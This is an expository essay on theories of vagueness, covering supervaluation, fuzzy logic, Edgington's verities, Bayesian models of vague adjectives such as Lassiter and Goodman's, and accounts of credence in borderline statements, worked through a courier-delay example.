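One response is to require that a valid argument's conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* (Keefe, 2021) shows that this would force us to give up one of the most basic rules of reasoning, the step from A and "if A, then B" to B. If A is true to degree 0.5 and B to degree 0.2, then "if A, then B" is true to degree 0.7, so the conclusion is less true than either premise. Alternatively, we could require only that completely true premises lead to a completely true conclusion. The sorites argument is then valid, but validity guarantees nothing about the conclusion when the premises are even slightly less than completely true.

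### Edgington's verities

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has a degree theory without the minimum rule. Edgington (2001), in *The philosophical problem of vagueness*, starts from the colour spectrum, where we can easily identify the colours but can't say at what point one ends and the next begins. It is natural to think that there is no such point. In earlier work, which Keefe discusses in detail, she gives each statement a "verity", a degree of closeness to clear truth. Verities run from 0 to 1 and obey the rules of probability:

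verity of (A and B) = verity of A × verity of B given A

The "verity of B given A" is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. In Keefe's example, Tim and Tek are both borderline tall, and Tim is slightly taller. If we decide that Tek is tall, we have to count Tim as tall too, so the verity of "Tim is tall" given "Tek is tall" is 1. If we instead decide that Tim is tall, Tek is still a borderline case, but he is near the top of those that remain.

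The same method gives the right answer for the courier. "22 minutes is acceptable" has verity 0.4. If we decided to count 22 minutes as acceptable, 18 minutes would have to be acceptable too, so "18 minutes is not acceptable" would have verity 0. The verity of "22 minutes is acceptable and 18 is not" is therefore 0.4 × 0 = 0.

The claim "18 minutes is acceptable and 22 is not" is more reasonable and gets a higher value. "18 minutes is acceptable" has verity 0.6. If we decide that it is true, the remaining borderline region runs from 18 to 30 minutes. Since 22 minutes is a third of the way through that region, "22 minutes is not acceptable" would then have verity 1/3. Multiplying the two verities gives the whole claim a value of 0.2, whereas the minimum rule gives it 0.6.

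Although verities behave like probabilities, they aren't credences, since the dispatcher could be certain that "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" has verity 0.5.

The three accounts give these results:

| Statement | Supervaluation | Fuzzy logic | Verity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes is acceptable | neither true nor false | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 minutes is acceptable or it is not | true | 0.5 | 1 |
| 22 minutes is acceptable and 18 is not | false | 0.4 | 0 |
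| 18 minutes is acceptable and 22 is not | neither true nor false | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| An extra minute never makes an acceptable delay unacceptable | false | 0.95 | 0 |

Edgington's treatment of the sorites relies on a result that the philosopher Ernest Adams proved for probabilities. A statement's shortfall, as the term is used here, is 1 minus its verity. In a valid argument, the conclusion's shortfall can't be greater than the sum of the premises' shortfalls. This is because the conclusion can fail only if at least one premise fails, and the value of "at least one premise fails" is never more than the sum of the values of the separate failures.

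Suppose we go from 10 minutes to 30 in one-minute steps. Each premise says that it is not the case that a delay of d minutes is acceptable while a delay of d + 1 minutes is not. "A delay of d minutes is acceptable" has verity (30 − d)/20. If we decided to count it as true, the borderline region would shrink to 30 − d minutes, and the next minute would take up 1/(30 − d) of it. The shortfall of the premise is therefore

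(30 − d)/20 × 1/(30 − d) = 1/20 = 0.05

It is the same at every step. Each of the 20 premises has verity 0.95, and their shortfalls add up to 1. That is just enough for the conclusion, "a 30-minute delay is acceptable", to have verity 0. The reasoning is valid, every premise is close to clearly true, and the conclusion is clearly false. (A model that measures the share of possible cut-offs gives the same figures.)

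Smaller steps don't change the total shortfall. With one-second steps, there are 1,200 premises with a shortfall of 1/1,200 each, which still add up to 1. Three of the one-minute steps can lose at most 0.15, so arguments from nearly true premises are fairly safe only when they are short.

The verity of the premises depends on how we phrase them. Keefe mostly discusses them as conditionals, with the verity of "if A, then B" equal to the verity of B given A, though she notes that the "not both" version is closer to Edgington's later treatment. On the conditional reading, some of the premises are far from true. The first step has verity 0.95, but "if 28 minutes is acceptable, so is 29" has verity 0.5, and the step from 29 to 30 has verity 0.

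Keefe's main objection concerns the short version of the paradox, which uses one general premise, that an extra minute never matters. Most people find this premise as convincing as the separate steps, but its verity is 0, so we can't explain its appeal by saying it is nearly true. Edgington replies that the long version is the basic one and we have to understand the general premise through its instances. Keefe finds this implausible, since nobody has considered most of the instances individually. We accept each of them because we already think such a small difference can't matter.

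Supervaluationists also need to explain why the general premise seems true, since on their view it is false. Keefe, a supervaluationist, suggests that people confuse it with a similar statement that is true, such as that no delay is determinately acceptable when a delay one minute longer is determinately unacceptable. Edgington could say this as well, but that explanation wouldn't rely on the degrees.

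It is also unclear what verities are. Decock and Douven (2017) observe that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should obey the probability rules. They try to derive verities from how our concepts relate to one another in a conceptual space. Edgington denies that verities are extra truth values, but *Verities and truth-values* contends that her arguments for this presuppose a particular conception of truth. Keefe asks why the conclusion is false if what decreases along the series isn't truth.

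### A cut-off in no particular place

Supervaluationists have to accept that some second is the last acceptable one, because this is true on every precisification. But no particular second is the last acceptable one on every precisification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a question of honesty, since supervaluationists assert that there is a threshold and then add that they don't mean there really is one, while epistemicists assert it and mean it.

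Fine replies that "some" works like "or", and which second makes the sentence true depends on the precisification. Supervaluationists can add that no second is *determinately* the last acceptable one, and that most people mean only this when they deny that there is a cut-off.

Statements about the future are a partial analogy. Suppose precipitation is coming and the temperature is close to freezing. Perhaps it is already true that it will rain or snow, although nothing yet settles which. This makes it easier to believe that a general statement can be true before any particular one is. But the weather will eventually make one of them true, while nothing will ever settle which second was the last acceptable one.

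Fine admits that excluded middle is counterintuitive for vague sentences. He accepts it because he thinks we can't explain penumbral connections without it, and because the alternatives look arbitrary. Edgington has to accept something similar, since "some minute is the last acceptable one" has verity 1, though the claim that any particular minute is the last has a verity of at most 0.05. The minimum and maximum rules make the quoted sentence half true.

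### Which precisifications are permissible?

A cut-off at 2 minutes isn't a permissible precisification of "acceptable", because it would rule out a 5-minute delay, which is clearly acceptable. So the permissible precisifications seem to be the ones that agree with everything that is determinately true. But we defined "determinately true" as "true on every permissible precisification", so we have explained each idea in terms of the other.

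Fine officially takes permissibility, which he calls "admissibility", as primitive, meaning that he uses the idea without defining it in simpler terms. This is reasonable in logic. For example, philosophers say that a necessary truth is one that is true in every possible world, and they learn a lot from this about how necessity works, even though it doesn't explain what "possible" means.

Appealing to permissible precisifications doesn't help much in deciding whether "acceptable" lacks a cut-off. An epistemicist could say that a precisification is permissible when, for all we know, it is the correct one. To rule this out, a supervaluationist might say that a precisification is permissible when nothing in the way people use the word excludes it. That avoids the circularity, but as Domosławski points out, use would then have to determine exactly which precisifications are permissible.

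### Are the degrees too exact?

It is hard to believe that one second separates acceptable delays from unacceptable ones, but it is also hard to believe that "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" is true to degree 0.5 exactly and not 0.49. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complains that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", since a degree theorist replaces one exact line with infinitely many.

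One reply is that exact degrees are only a model. A polygon with more sides is a better model of a circle, even though a circle has no straight sides. Similarly, exact degrees might describe a gradual change well without being real features of the word. This is a good defence of using degrees, but it leaves open what they are a model of.

Smith instead replies, as Williams explains, that many assignments of degrees are acceptable interpretations of our language and that nothing singles out one of them. This removes the false exactness by adding something very like supervaluation on top of the degrees. It doesn't repair the minimum rule, since "22 minutes is acceptable and 18 is not" would still be partly true on many of the acceptable assignments. Williams would rather derive the degrees from precisifications.

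Fine also doubts that a single scale makes sense for words that depend on several things, such as "chair" or "game". "Acceptable" is often one of these words. A delivery can be late, the parcel damaged and the courier rude, and it isn't obvious that there is one correct way to combine these into a number.

### Vagueness about where vagueness begins

The limits of 10 and 30 minutes in the courier example were a simplification, since nobody could say exactly where the borderline cases start. Twilight lies between day and night, and its beginning is just as unclear. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

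A single exact set of permissible precisifications would be awkward for supervaluationists, who wanted to avoid an exact boundary. Every delay would be determinately acceptable, determinately unacceptable or borderline, with two exact boundaries separating the three groups.

Fine solves this by repeating the method. Suppose we may start the borderline region anywhere from 8 to 12 minutes. An 11-minute delay is then determinately acceptable if the region starts at 12 minutes but borderline if it starts at 8, so it is a borderline case of a borderline case. The range of permitted starting points may itself have vague limits, which calls for a further level, and so on. In the resulting logic, something can be determinately acceptable without being determinately determinately acceptable.

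There is an exact line if the levels of vagueness stop somewhere. Fine suggests that if they never stop, the set of permissible precisifications (ways of making a word exact) may itself be vague, and what our language means would then be a vague matter of fact. He admits that it is difficult to give a convincing answer, and notes that we seem to have no intuitions beyond the second or third level.

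Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Sceptics point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people don't often say "a million million" either, but the phrase still has a meaning. The twilight example is more persuasive than either argument, since it only requires that we can't say exactly when twilight starts.

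Collins, in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders*, argues that Keefe's version of supervaluationism can't accommodate higher-order vagueness and that fuzzy logic may do better. But on the courier's scale, the degree of truth begins to fall at exactly 10 minutes, which is also an exact boundary. We could use an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it, but then not even a 1-minute delay would be completely acceptable. Iacona and Iaquinto let precisifications be permissible to different degrees, so that unusual cut-offs count for less. There may still be an exact point, though, at which a cut-off stops counting at all.

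According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine had changed his approach by 2020 and no longer thought that a single case could be indeterminate by itself. If we asked the dispatcher about every delay from 10 minutes to 30, he would have to withhold judgement somewhere, but not at any particular delay. Fine still won't deny that a 20-minute delay is either acceptable or not acceptable. He does deny the long statement that says this of every delay in the series at once, because it implies a cut-off. That statement is a law of classical logic, so Fine has given up the logic that his 1975 theory was designed to save. Williamson objects that the new logic rules out harmless inferences, and more of them than intuitionism, which already rejects some classical proofs.

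## Can vagueness be modelled as probability over possible cut-offs?

Supervaluationists treat a delay allowed by 95% of the permissible cut-offs the same as one allowed by 5%. Another approach keeps the range of cut-offs but gives each one a probability. If most of the probability lies on cut-offs above 20 minutes, a 20-minute delay is probably acceptable.

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who suggested in *General Semantics* (1970) that languages themselves might be perfectly precise, and that a community's habits select a fuzzy region of these languages rather than a single one. On this picture, English is a group of nearly identical languages that differ in details such as the minimum height that counts as "tall".

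Later writers turned the region into a probability distribution. The linguists Joey Frazee and David Beaver argued in *Vagueness Is Rational under Uncertainty* (2010) that it can make sense to use a word like "tall" even when people are unsure where its standard lies. If the cut-off is uncertain, the chance that a given height counts as tall is

P(height h is tall) = P(cut-off ≤ h)

This rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as h increases, although each possible cut-off is perfectly sharp.

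In *Vagueness as Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge* (2011), the linguist Daniel Lassiter put a person's uncertainty about words and about the world into one probability distribution. The distribution covers pairs, each combining a way the world might be with a precise language that people might be speaking. A listener can therefore learn about either from a single remark. Suppose a customer tells the dispatcher that her delivery was acceptable. He learns something about her standard if he knows the delivery was 22 minutes late, or something about the delay if he knows only her standard.

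Unlike Edgington's verities, Lassiter's probabilities are beliefs, so it makes sense to ask what they are beliefs about.

### Lassiter and Goodman's model

Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, in *Adjectival Vagueness in a Bayesian Model of Interpretation* (2017), derive a distribution over cut-offs from the assumption that speakers try to be informative without wasting effort. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (2022), explain the reasoning with a garden pole that somebody calls "long". If the cut-off were low enough for 75% of poles to count as long, the word would tell the listener very little. If only 1% counted, the word would be unlikely to fit the pole. The listener should therefore guess that the cut-off lies in between, and that the pole is a good deal longer than average.

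The model has a literal listener, a speaker who imagines that listener, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker. Let h be a person's height and θ the cut-off for "tall".

The literal listener knows θ and takes the word at face value. On hearing "tall", she rules out every height below θ and scales up the rest:

P_literal(h given "tall", θ) = P(h) / P(height ≥ θ), if h ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

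If the speaker says nothing, she keeps her original beliefs P(h).

The speaker knows the person's height and chooses between saying "tall" and staying silent. An option is better the more strongly it leads the literal listener to believe the true height, and worse the more it costs to say:

P_speaker(u given h, θ) ∝ exp(λ × (ln P_literal(h given u, θ) − cost of u))

Here u is the option, "∝" means "is proportional to", and λ measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. At λ = 0 the speaker chooses at random.

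The second listener knows neither the height nor the cut-off. She works backwards from what the speaker said to both of them at once, using Bayes' rule:

P_listener(h, θ given u) ∝ P_speaker(u given h, θ) × P(h) × P(θ)

Lassiter and Goodman make P(θ) flat, so before anyone speaks, the listener has no opinion at all about where the cut-off is.

Suppose heights run from 1 to 5, and the listener's prior probabilities for a stranger's height are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Each of the five possible cut-offs has a prior probability of 0.2. Let λ be 4, the cost of saying "tall" be 1 and the cost of silence be 0.

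If a person's height and the cut-off are both 4, hearing "tall" raises the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true height from 0.2 to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, because 30% of people reach the cut-off. The speaker's weight for "tall" is 0.67⁴ × e⁻⁴, or about 0.0036, and his weight for silence is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. He therefore says "tall" with probability 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0016), or about 0.69. If the cut-off were 1, "tall" would be true of everybody and give the listener no information, so the speaker would say it less than 2% of the time.

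In this example, the speaker's probability of saying "tall" is the same for everyone who reaches the cut-off. The listener can therefore multiply it by the share of people who do, and rescale the results to add up to 1:

| Cut-off | Share of people who reach it | Chance that the speaker calls such a person "tall" | Probability of the cut-off after hearing "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
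| 2 | 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.071 | 0.124 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.521 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.249 |

The most probable cut-off is 4. If it were lower, the speaker would rarely have bothered to use the word. If it were 5, he would use the word nearly every time it was true, but it would be true of only one person in ten.

The listener also learns a lot about the stranger's height, even though she still doesn't know the word's cut-off. Her expectation of his height rises from 3 to about 4.3, and the chance that he is 3 or shorter falls from 0.7 to 0.14.

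The running totals of the last column give the probability that each height counts as tall: 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.75 and 1. Height 4 is a borderline case that leans towards "tall". The jump between 3 and 4 is large only because the scale is coarse. On a scale of millimetres, few single steps would carry much probability, so the model can explain the appeal of the sorites premises the same way verities do.

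The model also explains why the meaning of "tall" depends on context. If the five heights were equally common, the most probable cut-off would be 5 instead of 4, with a probability of 0.39. Similarly, the standard for a tall basketball player follows from beliefs about basketball players' heights, so it doesn't have to be stipulated separately.

The result depends just as much on the cost the model assigns to saying "tall". The original example used a cost of 1. With a cost of 0, the most probable cut-off is 3 (probability 0.28), and with a cost of 2 it is 5 (probability 0.85). Xiang and colleagues point out that no theory fully predicts what the cost should be, so modellers estimate it from the data. This dependence on cost is acceptable in a theory of what listeners guess. It would be odder if the height at which people really become tall depended on the effort of saying "tall", although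 an epistemicist could reply that meaning depends on use and that effort affects use.

### How well do such models fit human judgements?

Xiang and colleagues compared the model with people's answers in three experiments. They used 48 sets of five pictures, half showing everyday objects such as candles and half showing geometric shapes. The pictures in each set differed mainly in one respect, such as how tall or how bent the object was.

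In the first experiment, 97 people chose the "most likely" picture in each set. The researchers avoided adjectives to measure what people expect of candles before anyone calls one tall. The share of people who chose each picture served as the prior P(h).

In the second experiment, another 116 people saw a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture it appropriately described. In the third, 135 people read that a speaker had seen, say, a candle and called it tall, and guessed which of the five candles it was. So the second experiment measured when people think a word applies, and the third measured what they learn from hearing it.

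The model predicts the guesses directly. To predict the ticks, the researchers assumed that the probability that a person accepts "tall" for a candle equals the probability that the cut-off is at or below the candle's height.

They also tested a rival model by the linguists Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke. In that model, cut-offs are conventions that a community settles on because they help listeners identify what speakers are describing. Members of the community already know how probable each cut-off is, so listeners don't have to work it out during the conversation.

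The table gives the R² scores, where 1 means the predictions line up perfectly with people's answers and 0 means they are no help.

| Adjectives | Lassiter and Goodman: when is it true? | Lassiter and Goodman: what do people infer? | Qing and Franke: when is it true? | Qing and Franke: what do people infer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| "Tall", "big", "wide" | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
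| "Straight", "full", "closed" | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| "Bent", "open", "striped" | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models predict what people infer from a word better than they predict when people think the word is true. That holds for all the adjectives together, but much of the difficulty with judgements of truth comes from words like "straight" and "bent", which have a natural end point on their scale. People nearly always kept "straight" for the straightest object, whereas Lassiter and Goodman's model predicted that they would use it more like "tall". For "tall" and "big", the typical vague words, the model predicted judgements of truth better than inferences. The overall result is therefore less damaging to a probabilistic theory of vagueness than it looks.

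The good scores also need some caution. Xiang and colleagues tried 110 combinations of cost and λ, and the fit of Lassiter and Goodman's model to people's inferences ranged from 0.26 to 0.81. The results also depended on how they measured the prior. When people rated the likelihood of every picture on a slider, the priors came out almost flat, and the models no longer reproduced the differences between kinds of adjective. They also acknowledge that a scale of five pictures may be too coarse.

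They then inferred a distribution over cut-offs from the ticks. Suppose 20% of people call the third candle tall and 75% call the fourth candle tall. The difference gives a probability of 0.55 that the cut-off is at the fourth candle. This method works on any set of answers that rises along the scale, so it would give the same 0.55 if nobody had a cut-off in mind and people simply became more willing to say "tall" as the candles got taller. Recovering a distribution over cut-offs from people's answers is therefore no evidence that they have cut-offs.

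One further result is some evidence against the idea that a single distribution underlies everything people do with a word. When the researchers put the cut-offs they had recovered from the ticks into a model of what people infer, the fit for words like "tall" was 0.58, compared with 0.78 for Qing and Franke's original. A mixture of the two reached 0.80. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the version with recovered cut-offs had no adjustable parameters, and the researchers treat it as exploratory. But people may use somewhat different standards when they judge a description and when they interpret one.

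### What the model leaves out

Lassiter and Goodman limit their account to scalar words, such as "tall" and "heavy", which place things on a single scale. They explain what listeners conclude when they hear such a word, but don't try to say when the word really applies.

The restriction to scalar words is a problem for "acceptable", which depends on more than lateness, but the problem seems solvable. Bernardy et al. use a probability distribution over the boundaries of a property in a "property space", where objects can differ in several ways. Each possible boundary for "acceptable" would be a line on a chart of lateness against damage, or a surface if the courier's manners counted too. The probability that a delivery is acceptable would be the total probability of the boundaries that put it on the acceptable side.

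The other restriction is harder to get around. A listener can use the model to work out how late a parcel probably was when a customer calls the delay "acceptable". But a dispatcher who already knows how late it was can't use the model to settle whether the delay was acceptable, because the model only describes what people learn from the word.

We can't use the model to find out whether there is a cut-off either, because it assumes that there is one. The probabilities of the possible cut-offs add up to 1 before anyone speaks and after any amount of evidence, so no data could persuade the model's listener that "tall" has no cut-off.

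### What is the probability about?

In some conversations the cut-off is an ordinary fact. A shopkeeper who asks for someone tall to reach a shelf may know that the person must be at least 185 cm tall. If he does, his assistant can be uncertain about the number and ask him.

Uncertainty about a meaning makes sense in other cases as well. Suppose a note contains a sentence that would mean "the man is sinking" in English and, in rather bad German, "the man is pensive". A reader who doesn't know which language it is in can use the formula

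P(the sentence is true) = sum over meanings of P(meaning) × P(true on that meaning)

Suppose she gives probability 0.7 to the sentence being in English, where it means that the man is sinking, and 0.3 to its being in German, where it means that he is pensive. If she thinks he is sinking with probability 0.9 and pensive with probability 0.2, her probability that the sentence is true is (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.69. The writer knows which language he was writing in, so one of the two meanings is correct.

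Participants in an online discussion debated whether every vague statement has many possible precise meanings and is strictly true or strictly false on each. On this view, each possible meaning of "The shop is 500 metres away" has its own margin of error. One participant objected that people who say such things have no exact margin in mind. They would count themselves right if the distance turned out to be 500.001 metres and wrong if it turned out to be 10, but somewhere in between they wouldn't know whether to call their own statement right or wrong. The participant asked what this would be uncertainty about, if someone wants to treat it as uncertainty, and what truth would settle it.

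Epistemicists can answer that there is an exact margin that nobody can find. But many people who like the probabilistic model don't want to accept hidden cut-offs, so they need something else for the probabilities to be about.

In Lassiter and Goodman's formulas, the speaker chooses his words for a listener who already knows the cut-off, and a second listener tries to infer what that cut-off was. Real speakers rarely have a cut-off in mind. When they don't, the second listener is trying to infer a number that nobody in the conversation had.

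### Ngo and Wentworth on irreducible uncertainty

Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, argues that Bayesians are wrong to assume that every claim is either true or false. He thinks a theory of belief should allow for claims like "The Earth is a sphere", which seems mostly true. He admits that he can't say what it means for a claim to be true to one exact degree rather than another, and he doesn't propose adopting fuzzy logic wholesale. In his view, we should think mainly in terms of whole models of the world, which can be closer to or further from the truth.

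John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replied in the comments that degrees of truth miss what is interesting about words like "large". People interpret such words differently depending on context, and a single number for how true a sentence is doesn't capture that variation. A Bayesian can instead model the interpretation as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly.

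Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend may never have thought about whether "extinct" covers a future in which people have altered their genes until they are a different species, or one in which everyone is frozen, to be revived later. In that case, Ngo said, there is no fact about whether the original claim included these possibilities.

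Wentworth accepted the example but denied that it was a problem. Let the variable S stand for the meaning of the friend's sentence. The friend's words, the rest of the conversation and any later explanation are evidence about S. But the mathematics allows some uncertainty about S to remain even for someone who knows the complete physical state of the friend or the world. When Ngo asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth said that nothing would.

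His example was the temperature of an ideal gas. In the standard model, each particle's velocity comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the temperature T sets the curve's width. Suppose somebody knows the velocity of every particle and uses Bayes' rule to infer T. The answer will be very close to the value calculated from the particles' average energy, but not exact, because a slightly different temperature could have produced the same velocities. This uncertainty about T remains even though nothing exists in this toy world except the particles, so there is nothing left to find out.

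How much uncertainty is left depends on the number of particles. If someone measures n separate components of velocity, the uncertainty about T is roughly

T × √(2/n)

This is about 10% of T when n is 200, and a few parts in a trillion for a real container of gas with about 10²³ particles.

Wentworth's example does show that his position is consistent. Probability theory allows a Bayesian to have a variable that stays uncertain given every physical fact, and the calculations still work.

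But it doesn't show that there is anything to be uncertain about. If the gas were in a large tank of water at a fixed temperature, T could be the water's temperature. The velocities would be evidence about it, and the remaining uncertainty would be ordinary ignorance, like the clerk's about her parcel. But Wentworth rules this out by saying that the particles are the whole world. We could also define the temperature as the average energy of the particles, but then anyone who knew the velocities could calculate it exactly.

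The uncertainty remains only if T is neither of these things. T is then part of an account of how the velocities arose, and nothing in the toy world corresponds to it. Two physicists with different priors would end up with very slightly different beliefs about T, and neither would be wrong. If "acceptable" is like this, the dispatcher's 0.5 is a feature of the model he uses, not a belief about a hidden fact.

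Wentworth seems willing to accept something like this. He notes that a programmer could build a Bayesian reasoner that is certain it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, and feed it pictures from a webcam. Its variables wouldn't correspond to anything in the room. He thinks the variables for meaning are much better connected to the world than that, but he agrees that they can't be reduced entirely to physical facts. This position answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives up the main appeal of treating vagueness as uncertainty, which was that there would be something to be uncertain about.

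More evidence also affects the gas and courier cases differently. With more particles, beliefs about T converge on a single value. If the dispatcher surveys 10,000 customers and half of them say that 20 minutes is acceptable, he knows quite precisely that customers are evenly divided. More answers would make him more certain of that split, but they needn't narrow the range of cut-offs.

### Predicting what people will say

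Wentworth also says that such variables can be useful for prediction, so the probabilities can be read more modestly, as being about how people will apply a word. Just as an estimate of T helps to predict the velocity of the next particle, a distribution over cut-offs can help to predict whether the next customer will call a delay acceptable.

Bernardy et al. describe word learning in similar terms. When learners meet a new situation, they estimate how likely it is that competent speakers would say a word applies. The examples they have learned from don't fully determine the answer, and some of this uncertainty can persist into adulthood. These probabilities are about a real fact, namely how competent speakers would use the word, so a child who isn't sure whether a large bush counts as a tree can ask her mother.

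The dispatcher could treat his 0.5 as a forecast of customers' verdicts and check it against what they say. If half of them say the delay was acceptable, he has learned what he was trying to predict, but he may still wonder whether the delay was acceptable. An epistemicist would say that half the customers are mistaken, while someone who thinks there is no cut-off might say that none of them are.

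Bernardy et al. say that their system is compatible with more than one account of vagueness. On one account, enough information about the world could make the boundary fully determinate, and the probability that a word applies would then go to 0 or 1. The formulas don't require this, so someone who thinks the boundary will never become determinate can use them too.

### Does vagueness obey the laws of probability?

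Ngo later objected more directly that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, does not follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of at least 0.8, to reflect the vagueness of "sphere". By definition, every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre, so "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre" should also have a probability of at least 0.8. But that sentence is clearly false, since the Earth has mountains.

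If this argument worked, it would count against any attempt to put probabilities on precise meanings. But it uses "sphere" loosely in one place and strictly in another. The Earth's radius is about 6,378 km at the equator and 6,357 km at the poles, a difference of roughly 0.3%. If "sphere" allows a difference of 1%, the Earth is a sphere, but then the distances from a sphere's centre to points on its surface can differ by up to 1%. The Earth's distances stay within that limit, even counting its mountains. If "sphere" allows no difference, the definition holds exactly and the Earth isn't a sphere. No single way of making the words precise makes both premises true and the conclusion false.

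A Bayesian can therefore reply that the meanings of "sphere" and "equally far" have to vary together. This is one of Fine's penumbral connections. Lewis's picture suggests a probability distribution over whole precise languages, which can preserve the connection in a way that a separate probability for each word could not. Ngo is right that people hear the conclusion as false, but a phrase like "every point" may be making them switch to a stricter standard halfway through the argument.

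He also suggests another way to draw the contrast, in which uncertainty describes what someone believes while the language stays fixed, and vagueness arises when people could still change which language they use, perhaps to coordinate with one another. Some philosophers who study evaluative language similarly think that when someone who already knows an apple is 84 mm across calls it large, she may be expressing a plan to use "large" for apples of that size and inviting others to do the same. If so, a person who hesitates over the word is undecided rather than ignorant. The dispatcher's 0.5 might then measure how close he is to calling 20 minutes acceptable, and he could settle the matter by deciding.

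### Categories as clusters

One commenter told Wentworth that most concepts lack crisp boundaries however carefully we specify the context. Wentworth replied that this is a problem about fuzzy categories, not fuzzy truth. He said the standard Bayesian approach is to treat categories as clusters.

A cluster model assumes that the cases we observe come from several groups, each with its own typical features, and that we can't see which group a case belongs to. Suppose deliveries are 12 minutes late on average when the roads are open and 28 minutes late when the bridge is closed. Delays in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the two groups are equally common. By Bayes' rule, a delivery that is 16 minutes late has a 98% chance of belonging to the open-road group. The chance falls to 88% at 18 minutes and 50% at 20 minutes.

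This gives a smooth change from one category to the other without any distribution over cut-offs. For many purposes it is a better model of categories than a single cut-off whose location is uncertain. It can handle several features at once and explains why a category is useful: a dispatcher who learns that a delivery belongs to the bridge group can infer something about the traffic as well as the delay.

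But the 50% is again a credence in a definite fact, because the bridge was either open or closed and the dispatcher can look up which. Once he does, the probability becomes 0 or 1, but the delay remains just as borderline a case of "acceptable". In other applications, the statistician introduces the groups to summarise the data, so nobody can check them independently. The group label then has the same status as the temperature of Wentworth's gas.

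In another comment under Ngo's essay, a user called tailcalled discusses where the clusters come from. A standard cluster model finds the groups that best fit its input features, and these may not be the categories that people use. If the features included the way people talk about things, the clusters might match our words quite well, but the model would be copying the category from people instead of explaining where its boundary comes from.

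The probability that something belongs to a cluster also doesn't measure how typical it is of the category. A penguin is definitely a bird, so a cluster model that had learned enough about penguins would give it a probability near 1 of being a bird. But a penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin, and someone predicting whether it flies needs to know that.

The difficulty is more basic for "acceptable". A perfect cluster analysis of a year's deliveries would show the dispatcher which delays resemble one another, but customers might still draw their line in the middle of the open-road group because they care about cold soup, not the bridge.

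## How strongly should one believe a borderline statement?

If "acceptable" has a hidden cut-off, the dispatcher can treat whether the 20-minute delay was acceptable like any other unknown fact, and have a credence of 0.5 that it was. Suppose instead that he is certain the delay is a borderline case and thinks there is no cut-off. Philosophers have recommended that he half believe the delay was acceptable, that he give that claim no credence, that he have a special kind of half-belief in it, or that he have several credences in it at once.

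The proposals are easiest to compare in a case that mixes vagueness with ordinary ignorance. Suppose the courier's log is smudged, and the delay is equally likely to have been 5 minutes or 20. Five minutes is clearly acceptable, and half of the candidate cut-offs allow 20.

- With a hidden cut-off, the dispatcher's credence that the delay was acceptable is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.
- Smith, the degree theorist, does the same sum, but for him the last 0.5 is a degree of truth. He also gets 0.75.
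- Field counts only the chance that the delay was *determinately* acceptable, which is 0.5. The delay can't have been determinately unacceptable, so "it was not acceptable" gets 0.
- The philosopher Stephen Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief. The dispatcher has 0.5 of the ordinary kind and 0.25 of a kind that belongs to vagueness.
- With one credence for each precisification, the answer is 0.5 if the cut-off is below 20 minutes and 1 if it is not.

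The table gives the values for "acceptable" and then for "not acceptable".

| Rule | The delay was certainly 20 minutes | The delay was 5 or 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cut-off | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Expected degree of truth | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Credence in determinate truth | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Two kinds of belief: ordinary | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Two kinds of belief: vagueness-related | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
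| One credence per precisification | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0 |

### Credence in determinate truth

Field proposes his rule in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*:

credence in p = probability that p is determinately true

If the dispatcher is sure that the delay was 20 minutes, his credence that it was acceptable is 0, and so is his credence that it wasn't. Field keeps the law of excluded middle, so the dispatcher's credence that it was one or the other is still 1. In ordinary probability theory, the credence that one of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of the credences in each, which here would be 0.

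A credence of 0 doesn't always mean firm disbelief. The dispatcher gives a credence of 0 both to "a 20-minute delay is acceptable" and to "a two-hour delay is acceptable". He is certain that two hours is not acceptable, but he gives a credence of 0 to "a 20-minute delay is not acceptable" as well. Field therefore suggests that we could describe a belief by an interval from the credence in p to 1 minus the credence in not-p. The two-hour delay gets 0 to 0, the 20-minute delay gets 0 to 1, and the smudged log gets 0.5 to 1.

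The rule also helps to explain "determinately", which Field compares with objective chance. Nobody has defined chance in simpler terms, but we understand it because we know how an opinion about a coin's chance of landing heads should guide our credence in heads. Similarly, Field thinks that to treat a question as indeterminate is to have credences in its two answers that add up to less than 1. The shortfall, which is 0.5 for the smudged log, measures how confident someone is that the question has no determinate answer.

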